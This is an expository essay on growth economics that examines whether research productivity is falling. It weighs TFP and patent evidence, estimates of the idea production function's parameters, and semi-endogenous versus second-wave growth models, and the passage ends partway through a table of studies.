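Suppose 100 researchers raise an index of technology by 2 points every year. When the index is at 100, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Fifty years later the index is at 200, and the same 2 points are growth of only 1 per cent. Measured research productivity has halved, although each researcher adds as much as before. In the idea production function, this is the case where φ is 0 and β is 1.

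In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argues that productivity grows by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. Guzey and colleagues similarly observe that, in the data Bloom and colleagues use, crop yields and US TFP between 1950 and 2014 lie close to straight lines. Of the main cases, only chip density grows exponentially.

Guzey and colleagues use an invented example to show how much the choice of measure can matter. Wheat yields start at 100 bushels an acre in 1970 and grow by 3 per cent a year. The growth rate slips gradually to 2 per cent by 2010, while the number of researchers stays the same. Research productivity has fallen by a third in percentage terms, but it has risen by 80 per cent in bushels, because yields now grow by 5.4 bushels a year instead of 3. For real computer chips, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if we measure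 percentage growth, but they calculate that it rose about 64,000-fold if we count the transistors added per researcher.

Either measure is acceptable, and the choice doesn't change β or r. Both answers about wheat follow from a β of about 0.4, since yields rise 2.7-fold while their growth rate falls by a third.

Switching to absolute gains also doesn't remove the decline in the US aggregate data. The percentage gain per researcher fell 41-fold while technology became about 3.3 times as advanced, so the absolute gain per researcher fell about 12-fold. If US growth had been exactly additive, with the same average growth in technology and research effort, β would be about 3.6 and r about 0.28, slightly below the published estimate. In a reply printed with Guzey and colleagues' essay, Bloom and colleagues similarly argue that if even linear growth takes exponentially more research, exponential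 growth is certainly getting harder to achieve.

### Growth that TFP misses

The objection to TFP itself is more serious. Guzey and colleagues point out that US TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Italian technology is unlikely to have gone backwards for half a century, so TFP must also reflect other things, such as recessions and how well an economy uses its workers and machines.

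TFP also misses most of the value of free services. Guzey and colleagues ask readers who earn $200,000 whether they would give up the internet or half their salary. Anyone who would give up half their salary values the internet at $100,000 a year or more, and almost none of that value appears in GDP. If the whole population had an unrecorded gain worth half of income, built up over 30 years, it would add about 1.35 percentage points a year to growth, which might roughly double recent TFP growth. In the earlier calculation for 2000–2014, doubling growth still left β at about 2.5, so r would be about 0.4. The assumed gain is generous, because Guzey and colleagues address the question to economists and software engineers, who use the internet more than most people. To eliminate the decline, true growth in 2000–2014 would have to be 41 times the official figure.

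Some errors in TFP instead make r look too high. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) cites an estimate that about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from market share moving towards firms that charge prices well above their costs. This raises measured productivity without any new technology. Subtracting it would lower both estimated technology growth and r.

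### Are newer researchers less able?

As research expands, it may draw in people who are less suited to it. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024), Ekerdt and Wu show that this can lower average research productivity, but only temporarily.

For example, suppose the 1 per cent of workers best suited to research would each have ten ideas a year, and the next 1 per cent would each have five. If the share of workers in research rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the flow of ideas rises by only half and the average falls from 10 ideas per researcher to 7.5, even though no idea has become harder to find. An economist who only counts researchers would see this as crowding, with a λ of about 0.6. Once the share stops rising, the average stops falling, because a growing population supplies both kinds of researcher in the same proportions. The long-run r is therefore higher than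 an estimate from the years of expansion would suggest.

Bloom and colleagues reply that their measure already accounts for differences in talent because it starts from R&D spending. Less able researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to measured effort. This adjustment works only if pay reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues doubt that it does and cite Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers. In 1976 Hewlett-Packard paid him $25,000 a year, only 1.2 times the average for men with a four-year degree.

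A survey of US professors suggests that differences in ability can be very large. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked researchers how much salary they would give up for more funding or fewer administrative duties, and inferred from their answers how productive each expected to be. Within a major field, a professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Salaries probably differ far less. The estimates rest on hypothetical choices and researchers' beliefs about themselves, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat them as plausible upper bounds.

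A wide spread of ability doesn't show that the average has fallen. Guzey and colleagues use data on computer chips to illustrate how much a fall could matter. They start from the 18-fold rise in research and cut it to 8-fold by counting only semiconductor research, as Bloom and colleagues do in one of their alternatives. They halve that by assuming that semiconductor firms now work on twice as many applications. Then they suppose that the typical chip researcher has slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, as the best people moved into software, and that this reduces ideas per person by a factor of four, which cancels the remaining increase. If they also allowed for firms becoming older and more bureaucratic, chip ideas would be twice as easy to find as in 1971.

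The factor of four is the weakest step in the calculation. It comes from studies of how often mathematically gifted children later obtain a patent, a doctorate or a scientific publication. These odds are weak evidence of how many ideas one working engineer has compared with another. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it implausible that the research needed to double chip density stayed constant, and they present the calculation as a test of how robust the 18-fold figure is.

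If today's average researcher were half as able as the average in the 1930s, and wages did not reflect this, falling talent would explain nearly one percentage point of the yearly decline for the whole economy. The value of r would then be about 0.4, as shown in the table.

### Research equipment as a missing input

The standard equation has a single research input, but researchers also need laboratories, instruments and computers. Growiec and colleagues add a stock of this research capital to the equation and estimate it on US data from 1968 to 2019. They build up the stock from past R&D investment, assuming that 15 per cent of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and measure new ideas by patent applications.

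Their main question is how easily researchers and equipment can replace each other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.7 to 0.8, so if researchers' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, laboratories increase equipment per researcher by only 7 or 8 per cent. An elasticity below 1 means the inputs are complements. If the amount and quality of equipment stayed fixed, the flow of ideas would approach a ceiling however many researchers an economy hired. Other versions of the model give elasticities from about 0.7 to 2.5, but most of them fit the data much less well.

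When Growiec and colleagues measure research output by patents, they find no long-run decline in overall research productivity. It falls until the 1980s, rises until about 2010 and then begins to fall again. They conclude that a shortage of the equipment needed to find ideas has held research back, and that ideas have not simply become harder to find.

However, the amount of equipment grew by 3.4 per cent a year, while the number of researchers grew by only 2.1 per cent. The shortage appears only after the model adjusts for productivity, which it estimates rose by 1.1 per cent a year for researchers and fell by 1.3 to 1.6 per cent a year for equipment. If a given amount of equipment yields fewer discoveries than it used to, that could itself be a sign that ideas have become harder to find. Growiec and colleagues partly accept this, saying that if ideas are harder to find, it is because researchers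 need better equipment to find them.

Much of the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues comes from the measure of output. When Growiec and colleagues use TFP growth instead of patents, the decline reappears, even with equipment in the function. In the best-fitting versions, researchers' productivity falls by 2.5 per cent a year and equipment's by about 3.5 per cent.

Patent applications also count absolute additions to knowledge, not percentage growth. Applications per researcher rose by 1.1 per cent a year, but the ratio of applications to patents in force, per researcher, fell by 1.3 per cent a year. If we treat patents in force as the level of technology, which grew at 2.4 per cent a year, β is about 0.5 and r about 1.9. Replacing the headcount with R&D spending divided by researchers' wages gives a β of about 0.7 and an r of about 1.5. Research productivity in percentage terms therefore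 still falls when measured with patents, but r is about five times as high as the estimate from TFP. The patent and TFP estimates of r describe different things, though, because a 1 per cent increase in the number of patents need not raise productivity by 1 per cent.

Counting equipment as a research input would, by itself, probably lower r. If equipment has a weight of one third, as Growiec and colleagues assume in their main estimates, the combined research input grew by about 2.5 per cent a year instead of 2.1, which makes r about a sixth lower than an estimate based on headcount. The correction matters less for estimates based on R&D spending, which already includes some of the cost of equipment.

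### Do new ideas still produce growth?

Estimates based on TFP combine two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag, Jack Liang, Peter Schott and Nikolas Zolas (2025, revised May 2026), uses the Census and patent records mentioned earlier to examine each step separately. The records cover nearly all private nonfarm US businesses with employees. They show the same puzzle as the national totals, since R&D has roughly tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed fairly flat.

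Patents vary greatly in importance, so Fort and colleagues also count citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. They find that:

- Patents per dollar of R&D, after inflation, rose across all firms. Among listed firms simple patent counts per dollar fell, as in older studies, but citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose.
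- In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its R&D by 10 per cent obtained about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the 2010s, it obtained about 4.8 per cent more.
- After accounting for research spending, patenting across all firms showed a clear long-run decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis.
- Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over time.

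The part of growth that firms' own patents do not predict declined, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues mention that things other than ideas also affect growth, including regulation and market structure. According to Good Science Project's *Recent Metascience News/Links*, the essayist Karthik Tadepalli draws on this research to argue that the bottleneck is in bringing ideas to market.

These results are good evidence against the strong claim that each researcher now produces fewer new ideas than in the 1970s. They are weaker evidence against a positive β, because patents per dollar measure the flow of ideas per unit of research, and that flow rises with technology whenever β is below 1.

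The results also depend on how well patents represent ideas. If firms now patent inventions they would once have kept secret, or file several patents where one was once enough, research will appear more productive than it is. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less valuable, the link between patents and growth would have weakened. This is reasonable for patented ideas, but they acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find.

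Harder ideas could also explain part of the growth that a firm's own patents do not predict. Firms learn from each other, and Fort and colleagues accept that weaker spillovers from other firms' ideas may have contributed to the decline. So the results do not show that the problem lies entirely outside research.

The relevant value of r depends on which output we want to predict. Research may have a high return in patents but a low return in TFP, because TFP also reflects any difficulty in putting ideas to use. If regulation or weak competition causes that difficulty, removing the cause would raise the return in TFP towards the return in patents.

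### The burden of knowledge and declining institutions

One reason ideas may get harder to find is the "burden of knowledge", an argument from the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones). As knowledge accumulates, researchers take longer to reach the frontier, which leaves less of their careers for discovery. They also specialise more narrowly, so projects need larger teams. In work published in 2009, Jones found that inventors' age at first invention and the size of their teams both rise as knowledge grows. Fort and colleagues note that he built a model linking these trends to slower growth but did not test the link on aggregate output.

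Lost time alone cannot explain much of the decline. If researchers retire at 65 and start work at 30 instead of 25, they lose an eighth of their careers. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, observes that the number of people doing research has grown greatly even after discounting for longer training. Larger teams could matter more. If an invention now takes four specialists instead of two, output per researcher halves. Combined with the shorter careers, that would be a 2.3-fold fall, far smaller than the 41-fold decline. The burden of knowledge could therefore explain the decline only together with the other common reason for harder ideas, that researchers made the easiest discoveries first. Both effects grow with the stock of knowledge, so they belong in β, and r doesn't need to be revised because of them.

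The main rival explanation is that research institutions have become worse. Ritter writes that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy appears to blame federal funding agencies and universities, while many economists think ideas have become harder to find. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating faster, either because it is climbing a hill (harder ideas) or because its engine is wasting fuel (worse institutions). In the idea production function, worse institutions would lower θ, the constant that sets the scale. If θ has fallen and we assume it hasn't, we will overestimate β and underestimate r.

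Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that moving existing funding and time between professors could raise scientific output to about 2.6 times its current level, which they again consider an upper bound. This is an estimate of waste today, and it doesn't tell us whether waste has grown. To see how much this kind of waste might explain, suppose there was none in the 1930s, and that all research, including research by firms, is now as badly allocated as the estimate implies for universities. Worsening allocation would then explain about 1.3 percentage points of the 5.1 per cent yearly decline, and β would be about 2.3 and r about 0.43. Excessive paperwork or an aversion to risky projects could add to this if they affect all researchers, because the estimate leaves out problems that moving resources between professors would not fix.

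Some of the evidence fits harder ideas better than institutional decay. Research productivity also fell in private seed and chip research and among firms in Germany and China, and it would be surprising if failures at American funding agencies had caused all of that. The timing does not clearly favour either explanation. Most of the fall in US research productivity since the 1960s came before the 1980s, and neither a growing burden of knowledge nor a steady decay of institutions would by itself produce such an uneven fall. The slowdown in TFP growth during the 1970s, which may have had little to do with research, probably explains some of the early fall.

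### Separating the fact from its cause

Ritter argues that Bloom and colleagues' paper, despite its title, mostly addresses whether science is slowing down rather than whether ideas are getting harder to find. The paper's central result is an accounting fact, that the US economy now gets much less proportional growth from each unit of research. Better measurement could change the size of this fall, but none of the corrections above comes close to eliminating it. To infer the causal claim that the growth of knowledge itself makes further discovery harder, we have to assume that θ stayed constant.

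Without that assumption, a β of 0 and a θ that fell by 5.1 per cent a year would fit the aggregate data equally well. If β is 0, a reform that stopped the fall in θ would keep growth constant without any more researchers, but if β is 3.1, it would have only a level effect. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* takes the second view and predicts that avoiding stagnation will most likely require more researchers or artificial intelligence.

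If institutions alone explained the decline, American research would have to be about one fortieth as effective as in the 1930s for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problems, which is very hard to believe. A mixed explanation is much more plausible. If less able researchers and worse institutions together account for 2 of the 5.1 percentage points, β is still about 1.9, and r is 0.53 instead of 0.32.

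## Does existing knowledge help or hinder new discovery?

A β of 3.1 is the same as a φ of −2.1, which means that past discoveries make new ones much harder. Even a β of 1.9, which allows for less able researchers and worse institutions, gives a φ of −0.9. Yet economists who measure knowledge by patents usually find a positive φ, often close to 1. With a φ close to 1, a researcher with twice as much knowledge to draw on would produce almost twice as many inventions.

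### Regressions of new patents on old ones

Taking logarithms turns the idea production function into an equation that economists can estimate by regression:

log(new patents) = constant + λ × log(researchers) + φ × log(patent stock)

The patent stock is a running total of past patents, usually with a deduction for obsolete ones. The regression estimates λ and φ separately, whereas Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and calculate β from that.

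Abdih and Joutz (2006), in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*, applied this approach to US data for 1948–97. They measure new knowledge by patent applications from US inventors, and the stock of existing knowledge by applications from both US and foreign inventors. They prefer applications to granted patents because grants also depend on how well the patent office runs. For example, grants fell sharply in 1979 because the office had no budget for printing them.

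Patents, researchers and productivity all rose over the period, and an ordinary regression can show a strong link between unrelated series that are both rising. Abdih and Joutz therefore use cointegration, a method for finding long-run relationships to which the series return after a disturbance. They find one such relationship for new patents, with a φ of 1.44 and a λ of 0.21. Doubling the patent stock would multiply the flow of new patents by 2.7, while doubling the number of researchers would raise it by only 16 per cent. When they count only domestic patents in the stock, φ falls to 1.

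Other studies using patents have found similar results. According to Abdih and Joutz, Michael Porter and Scott Stern (2000) estimated a φ of 1 from a panel of OECD countries, measuring each country's knowledge stock by its own patents. *The Determinants of National Innovative Capacity* (Stern, Porter and Furman, 2000) finds that a country's productivity in international patenting depends on its own knowledge stock.

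A φ of 1.44 is hard to accept at face value. It implies a β of −0.44, which means that a fixed number of researchers would produce ever faster growth. US patents did not follow that pattern, growing by less than 2 per cent a year on average. Abdih and Joutz's equation fits the data because it also includes a downward trend of 2.3 per cent a year.

### What the meta-analyses find

In their meta-analysis, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2018) combined estimates of φ from many studies and looked for reasons why they differ. The average was about 0.8, close to but below 1. They found no evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour clear results.

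An average φ of 0.8 means a β of 0.2, so research productivity still falls as knowledge accumulates, though slowly. But the evidence that φ is below 1 is weak. The working-paper version of *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017) reports a confidence interval that extends above 1, so the average alone cannot rule out Romer's assumption that β is 0.

The estimates also vary with study design. They tend to be higher when the stock of knowledge is measured by patents and when researchers can draw on foreign knowledge, and lower in studies of regions or of rich countries alone. Estimates from countries that are catching up may partly reflect how easily they can copy existing technology, so a φ somewhat below the average seems more likely for the United States.

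The same two economists published a companion meta-analysis of λ in 2020. Erdil and colleagues summarise it as finding fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. The average λ is only about 0.2, close to Abdih and Joutz's 0.21. In this case there is some evidence of publication bias. Estimates of λ tend to be higher in studies that measure research effort by the number of researchers or include links with other countries, and lower in studies of rich countries alone.

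### How much of the disagreement comes from λ and the trend

It is tempting to put the whole disagreement down to the difference between patents and TFP. But Abdih and Joutz's own patent data can produce a negative φ. Over their period, new patents grew by 1.7 per cent a year, the patent stock by 1.9 per cent and the number of researchers by 4.3 per cent. The regression equation implies that these average growth rates satisfy

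1.7 = λ × 4.3 + φ × 1.9 + trend

The table solves this for φ under three sets of assumptions.

| λ | Trend, per cent a year | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −1.4 |
| 0.21 | none | 0.4 |
| 0.21 | −2.3 | 1.6 |

The last value differs from the regression's 1.44 because Abdih and Joutz also allow for a jump in patenting after 1985 and for changes in patent rules in the 1990s. Still, the calculation shows how much φ depends on the other two numbers. With λ = 1, researchers should have produced many more patents than they did, so existing knowledge must have hindered discovery, whereas with λ = 0.21, more researchers would have added little, so existing knowledge must have helped.

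The trend matters just as much. Abdih and Joutz follow Zvi Griliches in attributing the trend to firms becoming less willing to patent their inventions as dealing with the patent system became more expensive. This is possible, but patenting for given inputs would also fall steadily if ideas were getting harder to find. Because the patent stock grew fairly smoothly before the mid-1980s, it is difficult to tell a negative effect of the stock from a negative effect of time.

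A low λ also reduces the β estimated from TFP. US research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year and TFP by 1.65 per cent, while TFP growth itself slowed by about 0.8 per cent a year. The value of β that fits these averages is

β = (4.3λ + 0.8) / 1.65

This gives 3.1 when λ is 1 but only about 1.0 when λ is 0.2, and φ rises from −2.1 to 0. So much of the gap between the patent and TFP results disappears once both use the same λ.

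### Why patents and TFP can give different values of φ

The rest of the gap could come from the units. Suppose productivity depends on the patent stock, P, through a fixed power γ (gamma):

A = c × P^γ

If γ is 0.1, a 1 per cent increase in patents raises TFP by 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that new patents follow an idea production function of the usual form, with its own difficulty parameter β_P:

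growth rate of P = θ R^λ P^(−β_P)

TFP then grows at γ times the growth rate of P. Writing P in terms of A gives

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ A^(−β_P/γ)

This is an idea production function for TFP with the same λ but a different β:

β for TFP = β_P / γ

φ for TFP = 1 − (1 − φ for patents) / γ

r for TFP = γ × r for patents

If γ is 0.1 and φ for patents is 0.69, then β_P is 0.31. When the patent stock doubles and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of patents falls by 19 per cent. TFP rises by only 7 per cent, but its growth rate also falls by 19 per cent. Because the same fall in growth follows a much smaller rise in level, β for TFP is 3.1 and φ is −2.1. In absolute terms, each researcher produces 61 per cent more patents a year but adds 14 per cent less to TFP. Economists studying this economy would therefore conclude that existing knowledge helps researchers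 if they counted patents, but hinders them if they measured TFP.

The conversion can't reconcile every pair of estimates. If φ for patents is exactly 1, β is 0 in both equations for any γ. If the patent φ is above 1, as in Abdih and Joutz's main result, φ for TFP is also above 1. For reconciling estimates, the difference between a patent φ of 0.8 and one of 1 therefore matters more than the numerically much larger difference between 0.8 and −2.1.

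### Is the link between patents and productivity weak enough?

Abdih and Joutz estimate γ as the second relationship in their data. They find a value of 0.108, which they describe as a 10 per cent rise in TFP for each doubling of the patent stock (strictly, about 8 per cent). Porter and Stern obtained a similar figure for OECD countries, and Griliches reported a range of 0.06 to 0.2 from more detailed data. Growiec and colleagues' patent data gave an r of about 1.9. Multiplying this by a γ of 0.17, which is within Griliches's range, would give the 0.32 found for TFP.

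The next table shows which φ for patents would match the US productivity record at different values of λ and γ.

| λ | φ for TFP | r for TFP | φ for patents if γ = 0.1 | φ for patents if γ = 0.2 | φ for patents if γ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | 0.32 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| 0.75 | −1.4 | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

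The patent and TFP evidence is compatible if γ is 0.1 or 0.2. The averages from the two meta-analyses, a φ of 0.8 and a λ of 0.2, match the productivity record exactly if γ is 0.2. This agreement is encouraging, but the two averages come from separate reviews and do not describe any single economy.

The last column shows why the puzzle isn't fully resolved. In Abdih and Joutz's data, TFP grew by about 1.4 per cent a year and the patent stock by 1.9 per cent. If the growing patent stock had caused all TFP growth, γ would have to be about 0.74. With a γ of 0.108, patents account for only 0.2 of the 1.4 percentage points, and most of the rest appears in the equation as a time trend with no stated cause. But the β of 3.1 comes from treating all TFP growth as the result of research. A low γ can therefore explain the gap only if most productivity growth came from something other than the patent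 stock, such as unpatented ideas or better management.

The estimate of γ is also very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.141, larger than the estimate, so the data are consistent with no effect or an effect three times as large. Since the conversion divides by γ, a small error in γ can greatly change β for TFP.

Abdih and Joutz explain the low γ differently. In their account, researchers benefit greatly from earlier research, but new technology spreads slowly into the rest of the economy. They suspect that the surge in patenting that began in the 1980s did not fully affect productivity until after their data end. If they are right, γ is too low because it misses those later gains. They also consider whether patents are a poor measure of knowledge. They leave patents out and look for a direct long-run relationship between the number of researchers and TFP, but find none. This suggests that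 patents are not the only reason for the weak link, though it doesn't show that they measure knowledge well.

### Changes in what a patent represents

Holding γ fixed assumes that a patent represents the same amount of knowledge every year. Applications by US inventors grew by 5.1 per cent a year from about 1985, far above the long-run average rate, and economists disagree about whether invention sped up as much. Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner, whose argument Abdih and Joutz summarise, attribute much of the increase to changes in the law. In 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court, whose rulings made patents easier to obtain and enforce. In the early 1990s Congress made the patent office depend on application fees, which gave the office a reason to process applications quickly and cheaply.

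Abdih and Joutz think most of the surge was real. They point out that the price of capital goods relative to other goods, which falls as technology improves, began to fall faster at about the same time. They also mention evidence that firms moved resources from basic research to applied work that was more likely to produce patents. This evidence could also count against their view, because such a shift would increase the number of patents even if the total amount of new knowledge stayed the same.

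At the growth rates above, a change in patenting habits can change the sign of φ even if it is too slow to notice from one year to the next. With λ at 0.21 and no trend, φ was 0.4. If firms gradually split their inventions into more patents, so that the knowledge in each patent fell by 1 per cent a year for decades, then the true flow of knowledge grew by 0.7 per cent a year and the stock by 0.9 per cent, and φ is −0.2. If firms instead became less willing to patent, and the knowledge behind each patent rose by 1 per cent a year, φ is 0.6.

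Weighting patents by how often later patents cite them would partly correct this problem, but Abdih and Joutz say the citation data did not cover the whole postwar period. When Fort and colleagues later used citations for the years since 1977, US firms' research looked more productive than it did from simple patent counts.

Even with these adjustments, existing knowledge plausibly helps researchers produce more patentable inventions, but not enough to keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate without more research. In the equation, φ is probably between 0 and 1 for patents, while for TFP it could be anywhere from about −2 to 0.

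### What identifies λ

Economists could estimate λ from sudden changes in research effort. The number of researchers can change much faster than the stock of knowledge, because one year's discoveries add little to everything found before. If a government suddenly pays for 10 per cent more research and the flow of ideas rises by 5 per cent while the stock of knowledge barely changes, λ is about 0.5.

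Useful sudden changes in research effort are rare. Abdih and Joutz mention one, a decline in the number of US research scientists and engineers in the late 1960s and early 1970s, probably because the government cut spending on space research after the race with the Soviet Union. Those cuts had little to do with how easy discoveries were at the time, as we would want in an experiment. But engineers who had designed rockets may never have produced many commercial patents, so a small effect on patenting wouldn't prove that research was crowded.

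Most of the obvious errors make λ look too low:

- Discoveries often arrive years after the research that led to them. A regression that compares researchers and patents in the same year, or the next, misses the later ones.
- Extra spending can raise pay instead of the amount of research. If spending rises by 10 per cent and researchers' wages by 5 per cent, effort rises by only about 5 per cent. A 4 per cent increase in ideas then implies a λ of about 0.8, but an economist who used spending without adjusting for wages would get 0.4.
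- Counts of researchers may include people whose work has nothing to do with the output in question, or leave out people in neighbouring fields whose work does. Random errors of this kind weaken the measured link between effort and ideas.

The opposite bias arises when a promising new field opens up. Firms hire more researchers because discoveries have become easier, and a simple regression attributes the whole increase in discoveries to the researchers. Economists try to correct both biases with instrumental variables, which isolate changes in research effort that have an outside cause. Studies that do this tend to find a higher λ, and Neves and Sequeira report that they also tend to find a lower φ. We would expect this pattern if ordinary regressions use poor measures of research effort and wrongly attribute some of its results to the stock of knowledge, which rises alongside it. If so,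 the true λ is probably above 0.2, and the true φ for patents is probably below 0.8.

Even a perfect estimate would combine the effect of duplicated research with the temporary effect of hiring less able researchers as research expands. An estimate from a period of rapid expansion may therefore overstate long-run crowding.

Studies of individual firms have a different limitation. If two firms race to develop the same drug, each may get more patents by spending more, partly at the other's expense. Firm-level estimates of λ don't include this loss, so the economy-wide value could be lower. Samuel Kortum's survey of firm-level and similar studies, which Abdih and Joutz cite, gives a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for λ.

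For many technologies the data are too poor to estimate λ at all. Researchers often cannot even reject λ = 0, the case in which research effort has no effect on progress, though Erdil and colleagues write that they should at least be able to do so before relying on a measure of effort.

### The common assumption that λ is 0.75

Many calculations avoid these difficulties by assuming that λ is 0.75. None of the regressions described above produced that number, which is above Kortum's range and nearly four times the average in the meta-analysis of λ. It looks like a round number chosen halfway between 0.5 and 1, and is best treated as a judgement rather than an estimate.

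The judgement is defensible because several of the likely errors bias estimates of λ downward. But those errors would have to be very large to reduce a true value of 0.75 to an average estimate of 0.2, and nobody has shown that they are. A range from 0.2 to 1 represents the evidence better than any single value.

The choice of λ matters fairly little for long-run growth, because r stays between 0.20 and 0.32 across this range if β is adjusted to fit US productivity data. It matters much more for a sudden expansion of research, such as one carried out by AI systems. In the earlier example with λ = 1, a tenfold rise in research effort immediately raised growth from 1.3 to 13 per cent. The same rise would take growth to about 7 per cent if λ were 0.75, and only about 2 per cent if it were 0.2.

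## Is research getting harder, or is it spread over more products?

The estimates of β and r above treat the US economy as one large research project, so they leave out the possibility that researchers have simply spread out over more products. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity for chips, crops and individual firms, which counts against this explanation, but its supporters have a reply. Most tests using national data favour this explanation.

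### How extra products absorb extra research

Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and the team of Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson developed the second-wave endogenous growth models in the late 1990s, often called Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In *Growth Without Scale Effects*, Young starts from Jones's finding that rich countries did more and more research without growing faster. He suggests that when invention becomes more profitable, people may invent more kinds of solutions to similar problems, such as more types of contraceptive, so total research rises but growth does not.

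Suppose a country makes 1,000 products and its population doubles. Each product now has twice as many customers, so profits rise and firms enter with new products. Entry stops at about 2,000 products, when sales per product are back to their old level. The country also has twice as many researchers, but they work on twice as many products, so each product has as many researchers as before.

If Q is the number of products and A is now the average technology of a product, the idea production function with β = 0 becomes

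growth rate of A = θ (R/Q)^λ

When research effort and the number of products both grow by 1 per cent a year, R/Q stays constant, and so does the growth rate of A.

In these models, a country's economy can keep growing with a constant population, and moving a larger share of workers into research permanently raises the growth rate. Population growth still adds a little to living standards because people value variety. *Schumpeterian Growth without Scale Effects* (Dinopoulos and Thompson, 1998) extends Young's model and argues that its transitional phase can explain why larger populations seem to have sped up growth before and during early industrialisation.

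A more general equation covers both schools:

growth rate of A = θ (R/Q^κ)^λ A^(−β)

The exponent κ (kappa) measures how strongly a growing number of products dilutes research. Many papers use β for it, but it is unrelated to the difficulty parameter.

| Model | β | κ | What keeps growth constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer (1990) | 0 | 0 | Constant research effort |
| Semi-endogenous | above 0 | 0 | Steadily growing research effort |
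| Second-wave | 0 | 1 | Constant research effort per product |
| Hybrid | above 0 | between 0 and 1 | Research effort that grows faster than Q^κ |

A common objection to second-wave models is that they need two parameters to take exact values, κ = 1 and β = 0. If κ were 0.5, each doubling of the population would raise the growth rate by 41 per cent (with λ = 1), and if β were even slightly above 0, constant research per product would no longer sustain growth. A semi-endogenous model works with any β above 0. The objection is weaker for small deviations, because with κ at 0.9 a doubling of the population raises the growth rate by only 7 per cent, too small a change to detect.

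### Two predictions

In logarithms, the condition for constant growth in a semi-endogenous model is

log A = constant + r × log R

Technology and research effort should therefore move together over the long run, and if research effort grows more slowly, technology eventually will too.

In a second-wave model, constant growth requires a constant R/Q. Few data sets count products, so economists usually assume that the number of products is proportional to employment or GDP. Under that assumption, research intensity, such as researchers as a share of workers or R&D as a share of GDP, should have no trend if growth has none, and a lasting rise in intensity should permanently raise growth.

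Semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian models both predict constant research intensity on a balanced growth path. In the semi-endogenous model, this is because the share of people doing research can't rise for ever. Herzer (2020) therefore argues in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* that a stable research intensity is not enough to reject the semi-endogenous model. Economists would also have to show that research effort and technology do not move together.

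### What a cointegration test does

Wheat prices in two neighbouring cities can each drift a long way over a century without returning to a normal level. But if the gap between them becomes large, traders buy in the cheap city and sell in the expensive one until it narrows. Statisticians call such prices cointegrated. Abdih and Joutz looked for the same kind of link in their data on patents and productivity.

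To run the test, an economist first uses a unit-root test to check that each series drifts, meaning that shocks to it last rather than fade. The economist then looks for a combination of the series, such as log A minus r times log R, that keeps returning to a fixed average. If there is one, the series are cointegrated, and its weights give an estimate of r.

In the semi-endogenous model, a combination of technology and research effort should keep returning to a fixed average. In the second-wave model, the combination should instead be of research effort and the number of products, with equal and opposite weights. This is equivalent to research intensity returning to a fixed average, so economists often apply a unit-root test directly to research intensity.

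The test's null hypothesis is that the series are not cointegrated, so a failure to reject it may mean only that the sample is short or the data are poor.

### What the tests found

The best-known test is Ha and Howitt's *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (2006, final version 2007). In their US data for 1950–2000, TFP growth averaged 1.4 per cent a year and had no significant trend. The growth rate of the number of researchers fell by more than two-thirds, both in the United States and in the five largest advanced economies combined. R&D stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent of US GDP every year from 1957 to 2000. Ha and Howitt found no cointegration between TFP and any of three measures of research effort, but all seven of their measures of research intensity passed the test for returning to a fixed average. The semi-endogenous model also forecast productivity less well, because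 it kept predicting a slowdown that had not happened by 2000.

*Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Madsen, 2008) extended the comparison to many countries and, for some of them, back to 1870. According to Herzer, Madsen found strong evidence that research effort moves with the number of products and relatively weak evidence that it moves with TFP. Ang and Madsen (2011) reached a similar conclusion for six Asian economies. *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications* (Saunoris, 2011), a follow-up on US data, also supports the second-wave model.

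Luintel and Khan (2009) instead find that data from rich countries fit the hybrid model, in which ideas get harder to find and the number of products also grows. Herzer's own tests favour the semi-endogenous model. He measures technology by TFP, the number of products by employment and research effort by the number of researchers, and avoids filling gaps in the data with estimates.

| Study | Countries and years | Method | Verdict |
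|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Howitt | United States, 1950–2000 | Unit-root and cointegration tests, forecasts | Second-wave |
| Madsen | 21 OECD countries, 1965–2004; 14 of them, 1900–2004; five single countries, the longest from 1870 | Cointegration tests and regressions of TFP growth | Second-wave |
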